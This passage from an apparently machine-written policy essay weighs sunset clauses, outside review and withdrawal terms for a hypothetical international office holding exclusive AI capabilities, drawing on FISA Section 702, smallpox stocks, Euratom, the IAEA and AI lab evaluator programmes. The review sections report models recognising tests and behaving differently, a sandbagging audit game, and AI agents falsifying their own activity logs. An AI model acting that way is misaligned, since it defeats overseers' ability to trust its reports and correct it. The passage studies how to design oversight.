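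## Time limits and why they often fail

Even if the Vulnerability Office served every qualified customer fairly, it could outlast the danger that justified it. Laws and treaties use four devices to limit how long a power lasts, and they differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

Under an *automatic lapse*, the power ends on a set date that can't be extended, so keeping it requires a new law or treaty. *Renewal by vote* also sets an end date, but a named body can vote to postpone it. A *duty to review* requires someone to study the power and report on it, but the power continues until someone repeals it. An *end tied to a condition* keeps the power in force until someone decides that a stated event, such as the end of a war, has happened.

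| Device | Who must act for the power to continue | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | The original lawmakers, by starting again | The power ends |
| Renewal by vote | The body that votes | The power ends |
| Duty to review | Nobody | The power continues |
| End tied to a condition | Usually nobody | The power usually continues |

Suppose the Office has thirty member states and needs twenty votes to decide anything. Eleven states can then close the Office if the treaty requires a vote to renew it, or keep it open if the treaty requires a vote to close it. Whenever between eleven and nineteen states support the Office, neither side has twenty votes, so the outcome depends on which default the treaty set.

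### Six months in Rome

In an emergency, either of the Roman Republic's two chief magistrates, the consuls, could name a dictator to carry out a specific task, usually to command a war. The dictator's power ended after six months at most, and no vote was needed to end it. From about 500 to 202 BC, dictators seem to have respected the limit, and many resigned early. The historian Livy says that Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army and gave up the office after about two weeks.

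The limit was easy to keep at first because the consuls stayed in office and the soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home. By the first century BC, generals had long-serving armies that depended on them for land and money. Sulla captured Rome in a civil war and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, but in 46 he took it for ten years and in 44 for life.

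Both men obtained legal authority for their longer terms because nobody in Rome was strong enough to refuse. An expiry date in a treaty could fail in a similar way if the Vulnerability Office spied on the ministers who were deciding whether to renew it.

### Surveillance powers with an end date

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly twice and then, in March 2006, made fourteen of them permanent. It set new end dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and access to business records, and for a related power to monitor suspects with no known link to a foreign group. Congress kept extending these three powers until March 2020, when the House and Senate could not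 agree on a bill and all three lapsed. Investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

The end date had helped to reassure members of Congress who doubted the Act in 2001, but a later majority could simply delete it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress has never removed its end date, but renewed it in 2012 and 2018. A short extension then ran until 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024), and Congress renewed it that month for two more years.

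In April 2026, Republican rebels in the House defeated five-year and 18-month extensions of Section 702. Congress instead extended it by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then by another 45, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House also passed a renewal until 2029 with stricter rules for searching Americans' data, but combined it with a ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up this bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

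CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed any extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June and left for a recess. Section 702 expired the next day.

The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. In March a court had reportedly approved another year of collection, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according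 to Banner and Backbone. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote.

The repeated deadlines did give critics some influence. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it turned the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' data into law. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law doesn't account for the whole drop, since the FBI had begun tightening its rules earlier, but the approaching deadline gave the bureau a reason to tighten them.

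A power can also lapse at its deadline for reasons unrelated to its merits. Arguments about digital currency and a political appointment helped end Section 702, and a member state might similarly refuse to renew the Vulnerability Office because of a trade dispute.

### The last smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, may keep the live virus. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO first planned to dispose of both stocks in 1993 but put this off under pressure from the United States and other rich countries.

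In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for the smallpox virus to be destroyed in 1999. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus "up to, but not later than, 2002", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). In 2002 it authorised them to keep the virus for longer, and in 2011 it put the decision off until 2014, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*. It has still not set a new date for destruction. The latest decision, in 2024, endorsed keeping the virus and scheduled another review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

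The Assembly still says that the laboratories should destroy the virus. But according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), its members must first agree on a date, once research crucial to fighting an outbreak no longer requires the virus. Because the members decide by consensus, the United States and Russia, which hold the virus, can block a date. The research condition is also hard to satisfy. In 2018, just after American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, most of WHO's advisers thought scientists still needed the live virus to develop a second drug that worked differently.

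The delay may be wise. Scientists have made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA, so destroying the two stocks would no longer ensure that smallpox was gone for good. In 2014 forgotten vials turned up elsewhere in the United States, and six contained live smallpox virus. But the two laboratories did not have to win this argument, because they keep their stocks whenever the Assembly fails to agree.

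### Euratom's seven-year clause

Article 76 of the Euratom Treaty did not end the Supply Agency's monopoly, although it resembles a sunset clause. Under the article, the Council of national ministers "may confirm" the whole supply chapter seven years after the treaty took effect. If the ministers do not, they must adopt new rules. Confirmation required only a simple majority, whereas new rules required unanimity. The article does not specify what happens if the ministers do neither.

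The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. A month earlier, the European Commission had proposed a revised chapter, and France had warned that the legal position would become completely uncertain unless the Council confirmed the old rules by the end of the year. The Council did not confirm or replace the old rules.

France then treated the supply chapter as if it had expired. Without going through the Agency, its atomic energy commission bought 3,555 kg of lightly enriched uranium from West Germany, got plutonium from Canada and Italy, and supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy. The European Commission discovered the deals mainly through inquiries in 1968 and sued France in March 1971.

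The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) records France's argument that failing to confirm the rules could not have the same effect as confirming them. France also said the rules had lost their purpose, because they were written in expectation of a uranium shortage and there was now a surplus. According to France, some governments liked the unconfirmed rules because they could avoid thinking about long-term supplies until a crisis came.

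The Commission replied that if the treaty's drafters had wanted the rules to end after seven years, they would have said so. It added that a simple majority could hardly revive expired rules when adopting new ones required unanimity, so the power to confirm the old rules made sense only if they were still in force.

The Court ruled against France. It reasoned that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it. They could take those powers back only under an express provision, and Article 76 contained none. Letting the rules lapse with nothing to replace them would have left a gap in an area where the treaty required a common policy. The old rules therefore remained in force "on a temporary basis" until the Council decided. The uranium surplus did not matter, because a rule stays binding even when market conditions make it less necessary.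 France could have sued the Council for failing to act if it disliked the uncertainty.

The Court's reading fits the text better than France's. But the temporary rules have lasted more than sixty years, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* still contains the seven-year clause. After the judgment, any government that liked the old rules could veto new ones and had no reason to ask for confirmation. If Article 76 had said the chapter would expire, the monopoly's supporters would have needed four of the six governments to vote to keep it. They might have won that vote, but they would have had to explain why Europe still needed the monopoly when uranium was plentiful.

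### How American ownership ended without a deadline

The US government once owned all the fissile material in the country, and gave this up without a sunset clause. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government title to the material. The 1954 Act let companies run reactors under licence, but they had to lease their fuel from the federal Atomic Energy Commission. In 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let companies own the fuel, and the government phased out leasing for power stations by 1973.

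By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so total government control no longer protected an American monopoly. President Eisenhower also wanted American companies to develop nuclear power and sell it abroad. By 1964 electricity companies had begun to order reactors for commercial reasons, and the government would have had to tie up a lot of public money to own all the fuel for a growing industry. The Atomic Energy Commission itself supported letting companies own the fuel.

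The reform was also easy to accept because Congress could end public ownership of the fuel and keep the licensing and nuclear safeguards that already protected it. The government also kept its monopolies on nuclear weapons and, for several more decades, on uranium enrichment.

A monopoly on finding software flaws would face similar commercial pressure, because security firms would want to enter the business. Few companies would profit from ending a monopoly on pathogen design, so it would face much less pressure and, without a deadline, could last indefinitely, as the smallpox stocks have.

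### A clause for the Office

The Office's treaty could include a clause like this:

> The exclusive right to each listed capability ends after two years. Twenty members may renew it for two more years, up to three times, by a separate vote on that capability. The right ends sooner if an independent panel finds either that two developers outside the Office have matched the test score recorded when the right began, or that the defences listed in the annex are in place. When the right ends, the licensing rules in the annex apply to everyone, including the Office. Penalties for earlier breaches remain in force. Members may change this clause only by a new treaty.

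The term is two years, rather than the original example's ten, because the cost of building a model with a given capability falls every year. With three renewals, the right could last at most eight years. Separate votes would stop members from bundling the renewal for flaw-finding with the one for pathogen design, or with an unrelated measure, as the House did when it combined Section 702 with a measure on digital currency. The fifth paragraph would prevent an ordinary vote from making the right permanent, as a vote in Congress did for most of the Patriot Act's expiring sections.

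The test score in the second paragraph stays fixed. Suppose the Office's model scores 60 on a hacking test when the right begins, and a year later its newest model scores 90. If two other developers then reach 60, the right ends, even though the Office is still ahead. To keep the stronger capability to itself, the Office would have to persuade the members to list it separately. Without this rule, the Office could renew its monopoly by improving its model.

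For flaw-finding, the annex could name a hundred widely used programs and treat defences as ready once the programs' makers had repaired 95 per cent of the serious flaws that the original model found. It should not require perfect software, because every new version brings new flaws and the condition might never be met. For pathogen design, the defence might be the ability to produce a vaccine against a new virus within weeks. Developing that ability could take decades, so the end date would matter more.

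Both conditions can only shorten the two-year term. If member governments blocked the panel's work, the exclusive right would still end on its normal date. The smallpox decisions lack this protection because the laboratories may keep the virus until the Assembly agrees on a date for destroying it.

A competitor could try to end the monopoly early by publishing its own hacking model. The treaty could punish the publisher, but once criminals have the model, prolonging the exclusive right would only stop honest security firms from using the same capability for defence.

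The licensing rules in the third paragraph matter because members will be afraid to let the Office's right expire if the alternative is no control. In the Section 702 debate, officials could warn that a lapse would put lives at risk. If the alternative to the Office is licensed and inspected firms, members can let its right expire with less risk. The annex could ban the pathogen design capability except in a few approved laboratories.

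### Waiting for the deadline

Hobbes objected to temporary rule because he thought people would return to war when it ended. With AI, the worry is that competitors and attackers will prepare for the end date and that nobody will cooperate as it approaches.

For example, suppose a company could make $3 million by secretly training a forbidden flaw-finding model. The Office would find out and refuse to serve the company for as long as the exclusive right lasted, which would cost the company $1 million a year. In the last year of a right that nobody can renew, this threat is worthless, so the company cheats. If members instead decided each year whether to renew the right, with a probability *p* of renewal, the expected cost of being shut out would be

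*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*) million dollars.

This reaches $3 million when *p* is three-quarters. The possibility of renewal can therefore keep the company honest only if renewal is likely, but a time limit is weak if members nearly always renew the right.

Penalties work better if they still apply after the end date. If the company must pay a $4 million fine no matter when the breach is discovered, cheating is unprofitable even in the final week. Section 702's transition clause similarly extends the duty to cooperate. Some telecommunications companies had indicated that they might stop helping if the law expired, but existing orders still bind them, and the surveillance court can enforce those orders.

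An attacker who waits until the Office's exclusive right expires gives software makers time to repair the flaws he would have used. He would still need a licence to use a powerful flaw-finding model legally, and he could have tried to get one illegally before the right expired. Delay does not protect people from a new virus in the same way, but someone who wants to cause a pandemic gains little by waiting if the monopoly on pathogen design is replaced by a ban that exempts a few approved laboratories.

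## Outside review of a body that works in secret

When the member states vote on renewing the Vulnerability Office's exclusive right, they would need to know how the Office has used it. Most of its work would be secret, so they would have to rely on reviewers.

Suppose an employee of the Office searches a finance ministry's payroll software for flaws, although the ministry never asked for this. A reviewer needs four powers to deal with it:

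- to *see* the record of the search
- to *understand* that it was preparation for a break-in
- to *object publicly* if the director ignores a private warning
- to *stop* further searches of that kind

A reviewer with only the first two can do no more than complain to the people who broke the rule.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the practical ability to monitor or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. The Office could have a perfect off switch and still misuse its model for years if only the director who ordered the misuse could press it.

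Rosenbacke and colleagues use bank supervision as their example of institutional control. A supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. But a supervisor might never use its strongest powers. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want AI developers to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop.

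Reviewers could also abuse that power. A member state whose spies rely on a flaw might persuade a friendly reviewer to halt the search that would find it. The treaty could let any reviewer suspend a type of search for three days and require a court's approval for a longer suspension.

### Secrets that expire

Reviewers can't publish everything they see, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But an official who has misused the model can use the same rule to hide the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that governments classify the content of a record but never its existence. The Office could publish how many searches it ran each month, and how many of them nobody had requested, without revealing any flaw.

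Secrecy is less of a problem for software flaws than for pathogens, because a flaw is of little use to attackers once users install the repair. The treaty could require the Office to publish its full search log after a year, except for flaws that haven't been repaired. A pathogen design may stay dangerous for decades, so the public might never see a laboratory's log.

Until publication, reviewers would probably read only a sample. Suppose the Office runs 100,000 searches a year and 20 of them are abuses. Reviewers who read a random 1 per cent have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one abuse, and those who read 10 per cent have an 88 per cent chance. The 88 per cent falls to 64 per cent if they recognise an abuse only half the time, and either chance may be zero if the Office chooses the sample.

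### A court that usually hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule in secret on requests to monitor suspected spies. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from other federal courts. They can read classified evidence and refuse a request, but they normally hear only from the government's lawyers.

From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. The low number of refusals makes the judges look more lenient than they were, because government lawyers often amend or withdraw a weak application before the court refuses it. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that over three months about 24 per cent of applications had changed substantially after the court raised questions.

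The court's more serious failures happened because the judges lacked information. From 2006 they let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2009 Walton learned that the agency had been breaking the court's privacy rules from the start and had misdescribed the programme to the judges. In 2011 another judge, John Bates, found that the agency was also collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting a major programme.

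In both cases the judges found out because the government told them. The public learned about the phone records only when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked a court order in 2013. Two years later an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

Congress responded in 2015 by creating a panel of outside lawyers to advise the court in important cases and requiring the government to publish significant opinions where possible. Routine applications still went largely unchallenged. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. He then examined 25 other applications and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them, though the department judged nearly all the problems minor.

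The judges had seen only what the FBI gave them, but the inspector general could read the FBI's own files. A secret court overseeing the Office would need similar investigators with direct access to the Office's machines.

### Inspectors who bring their own instruments

The IAEA's inspectors take their own measurements and do not work for the government they inspect. They can check an enrichment plant by measuring the uranium that enters and leaves, while the operator keeps the design of the centrifuges secret. Inspectors at the Office could similarly check who requested each search and which system it targeted, without reading about the flaws it found.

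Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment, partly at a site they were visiting. The discovery of this work led to the Additional Protocol. The Office's reviewers would face the same problem if they could inspect only the computers on an official list.

IAEA inspectors in North Korea recognized the problem but could not stop it. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspicious sites, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

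Governments can also ignore an inspector who finds nothing. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

The Office should be easier to stop than a country, because it would have no army and would depend on its members for money. But the treaty would have to let the reviewers act on their own, since a political council may deadlock.

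### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. In the mid-1960s, its researchers estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, and the commission withheld the study until 1973. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's safety experts expressed doubts about its rules for emergency cooling.

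Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing, and a separate agency took over promotion, research and nuclear weapons. Many of the regulators moved from the old commission to the new one. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

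The reform also left the government's weapons plants, the most secret part of the industry, largely in charge of their own safety. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board for them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Department of Energy must give this board access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. Congress had let the regulator of ordinary power stations shut them down, but it gave the board no such power over the weapons plants. Governments would be tempted to limit outside review of the Office in the same way.

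### Washington's unpublished framework

The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order called for. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There seem to be no reports of its publication since. The last question matters for outside review because an allied government's testers could check the American results only if they had access to the model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*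 reports that the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access.

The reasons for keeping the classified benchmark secret don't apply to the rules about who must do what, and a company needs to read those rules to show that officials broke them.

The government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has also become less independent. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre, part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it influence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre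 had stopped publishing its safety reports.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

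Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the system through which companies will report breaches and jailbreaks. Both therefore have duties to agencies that want to use powerful models, and the White House also expects the force to protect American leadership in AI. Congress ended a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the agency that both promoted and regulated the industry.

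The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

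OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but the public got only a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was missing, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

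Depending on their task, the assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

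Apollo's right to object publicly is stronger than the summer evaluators' was. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

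None of the four seems to have the power to block a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues found in October that no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. This is a reasonable argument for supervising what leaves the building, but a weak one against giving evaluators the power to stop a run or release, since they can use that power without taking anything away.

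### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse's study comes closest to a design for reviewing a secret AI monopoly. She interviewed experts about how to make a single American AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. The weaknesses listed in the table are drawn partly from her study.

| Feature | What it should prevent | Weakness |
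|---|---|---|
| Regular reports, emergency channels and protection for dissenters | Managers burying or punishing a warning | The law may not protect staff who report a danger they can't prove |
| Pauses that any technical employee can start | Leaders pressing on despite danger | A saboteur could use them, and longer pauses need senior approval |
| A civilian board of experts with legal power over training and internal use | Project leaders approving their own work | The board itself concentrates power, and experts disagree about the risks |
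| Internal auditors and a separate team to estimate risk | Superficial safety work and convenient estimates | Few people know both AI and auditing, and forecasts are unreliable |
| A geopolitics division with plans for crises, including an internal power grab | Leaders improvising, or seizing power | Its planners work for the project they may have to resist |
| A project to develop ways of verifying treaties | A race that continues because nobody can check a rival's promise | The technology may not be ready in time |
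| Board-approved limits on automated AI research | Research that moves too fast to supervise | The board may not understand what it is limiting |

The power to pause is unusually strong. A junior employee could halt a training run immediately, and the technical team might then have to convince the board that it was safe to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary because she thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

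The design is much better at catching accidents than abuse, because the study leaves out the danger of concentrated power. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, and elected officials and diplomats would decide how to use it. If a president used a safe model to spy on opponents, the board would have no clear authority to object. An inspector general could report to Congress, with secrets removed from the public version, but could not stop the spying.

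### When the reviewers know less than the model

Even reviewers with complete access may not understand what they see. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works for simple software, such as the programs some American judges use in sentencing, because a trained person can follow the calculation. Frontier models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so publishing more documents helps less. Rost's ratings of six oversight systems are one person's judgments, and he accepts that the weakest systems may be weak because companies designed them that way.

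More direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), its researchers and outside colleagues ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of them set up to score below their real ability in tests. The other team could not reliably identify which ones.

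Further training on a correct example did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could make them look deceptive. The first team had built in the deception deliberately, so the experiment shows that a competent reviewer could miss such behavior in a commercial model, not that commercial models behave this way.

The amount of material made the Hugging Face attack hard to investigate. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. The agents had also falsified some of their own activity logs, so reviewers need records that the model can't alter.

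An exclusive right would make the Office harder to review, because nobody else could legally have a comparable model to help read its logs. The members could let reviewers run the Office's model on machines outside the Office's control, but a model that had learned to hide misconduct might also hide it from the reviewers. A model from another developer would be a better check. However, a model that could recognise every attack could probably carry out many of them, which would make the reviewers a second holder of the dangerous capabilities.

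## Leaving the arrangement, and ending it

If the Vulnerability Office's director ignores the reviewers, the office's customers and member states can keep complaining or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice, which is trying to improve an unsatisfactory relationship through communication, and exit, which is withdrawing from it (*Exit and voice*, 2008). Each can strengthen the other. For example, a director has more reason to listen to a bank that could take its fees elsewhere.

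Letting customers leave can also weaken the pressure on a provider to improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked why Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses. Washington Monthly quotes his remark that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want "some limited opportunities for exit" for the critics who make them most uncomfortable. If large banks could buy flaw-finding abroad and rural hospitals could not, the Office would lose the customers best able to make it improve.

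### Customers, members and founders

Customers cannot switch to another supplier because the Office has an exclusive right, so they have to rely mostly on influencing the Office itself. Besides the appeals that come with the access duty, the treaty should give them some say over fees and waiting times.

A member state leaves by withdrawing from the treaty. It then stops paying and no longer has to prevent its own companies from running flaw-finding models. One departure from a body of thirty might not worry the director much, but a credible threat by ten members to leave would.

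The founders can also exit together by dissolving the Office. An automatic lapse ends the exclusive right without a vote, but dissolution requires a decision, including about what happens to the weights. Giving each member a copy would increase the number of holders from one to thirty, and destroying every copy would leave defenders without the tool, so it is probably best to transfer the weights to a few licensed firms.

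### What a leaver takes along

If a departing member takes a copy of the model, two parties hold it, and the other members have a reason to demand copies too. If the member leaves with nothing, the Office can treat its members badly because they would lose too much by leaving.

Suppose the Office's searches are worth $50 million a year to one member, which would need three years and $200 million to build a replacement. Leaving would cost it $350 million, including the lost searches, so it will tolerate mistreatment that costs it almost that much. If the treaty let it keep receiving searches for those three years at the usual fee, leaving would cost only $200 million. The member could then threaten to leave more credibly, and the Office would not have to hand over the weights. But the member would still be building a second flaw-finding model, which the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

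The founders could write several other terms into the treaty, though some are hard to verify for software.

| Term | Purpose | What anyone can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Gives the others time to respond | The date, but not secret preparations |
| Return of material | Takes back the leaver's copy | That one copy came back |
| Deletion | Destroys the leaver's copy | That a particular disk is gone |
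| Compensation | Pays whichever side loses out | The payment, once both sides agree on a value |
| Continued inspection | Keeps checks going after exit | Activity in large data centres, but not on a few chips |
| Shared custody of weights | Stops any member from unlocking the model alone | The lock, but not copies made while the model was unlocked |
| Freedom outside the mandate | Lets the leaver keep its other AI | Whether its companies were free to build it |

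Deletion is the least reliable of these. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to check that a model has forgotten particular training data. It reports that some of these checks rely on training logs that cheaters can forge, while more secure cryptographic methods need a lot of computing power. Proving that nobody has kept a copy of the weights is harder still.

Shared custody avoids some of this trouble. The Office could encrypt its weights and split the key by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, any *k* members can combine their points to recover the key, but *k* − 1 members can learn nothing about it from theirs.

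If there were thirty members and unlocking the model took twenty points (*k* = 20), a state that left would take only one point, which is useless by itself. If eleven left, the other nineteen could no longer unlock the model. Members could therefore restrain the Office by leaving, without spreading the capability. The weakness is that the Office has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre could copy them then. The Office would also have to lock the model again at regular intervals, or the departure of eleven members would not affect a copy that was already running.

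A guaranteed freedom to build everything outside the mandate also helps, because a member with its own AI companies, chips and engineers can replace the Office's service much sooner than one that gave them up. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a similar proposal for international projects to limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially automated AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible.

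### North Korea and Article X

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. According to *NPT Withdrawal*, the notice was meant to let the Council deal with any withdrawal that threatened international peace.

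North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended that notice on the last day of the three-month notice period. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served its notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003). Three months later, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure, Voice of America's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported.

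The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. By May 2026 the country had carried out six tests and probably had dozens of warheads, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). A longer notice period would have helped only if the Council had been willing to act during it, and the Council let more than three years pass without imposing sanctions.

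Article X also does not require a departing state to return anything it acquired as a member. Withdrawal ends inspections as well. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that North Korea's safeguards agreement, which gave inspectors access, lasted only as long as its membership. Other states therefore lost the right to inspections when they had the most reason to want them.

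The Office's treaty should require inspections to continue for several years after a member leaves. A former member could still turn inspectors away, so each state might pay a large deposit on joining, which the other members would return only after those inspections. The threat of losing the deposit would not stop a government determined to build a cyberweapon.

### How much notice

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that limits the computing power used in AI training. The recommendation assumes that a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country could finish a data centre, and the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. The draft ban by Scher and colleagues would require twelve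 months' notice, and the withdrawing country would have to help assure the others that it will not build dangerous AI.

Short notice protects a member that needs to respond to an outsider, while long notice protects the members that stay. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Leaving it out would be a mistake for the Office, because its members also need protection from the Office itself.

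A six-month notice period might be a reasonable compromise for a monopoly on finding software flaws. Software makers could use the time to repair the flaws the Office had already found, which would reduce the harm a departing member could do with its own model. No plausible notice period would be long enough to prepare defences against designed pathogens, so there the treaty would have to rely on keeping the weights and the most dangerous knowledge away from members.

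### Britain leaves Euratom

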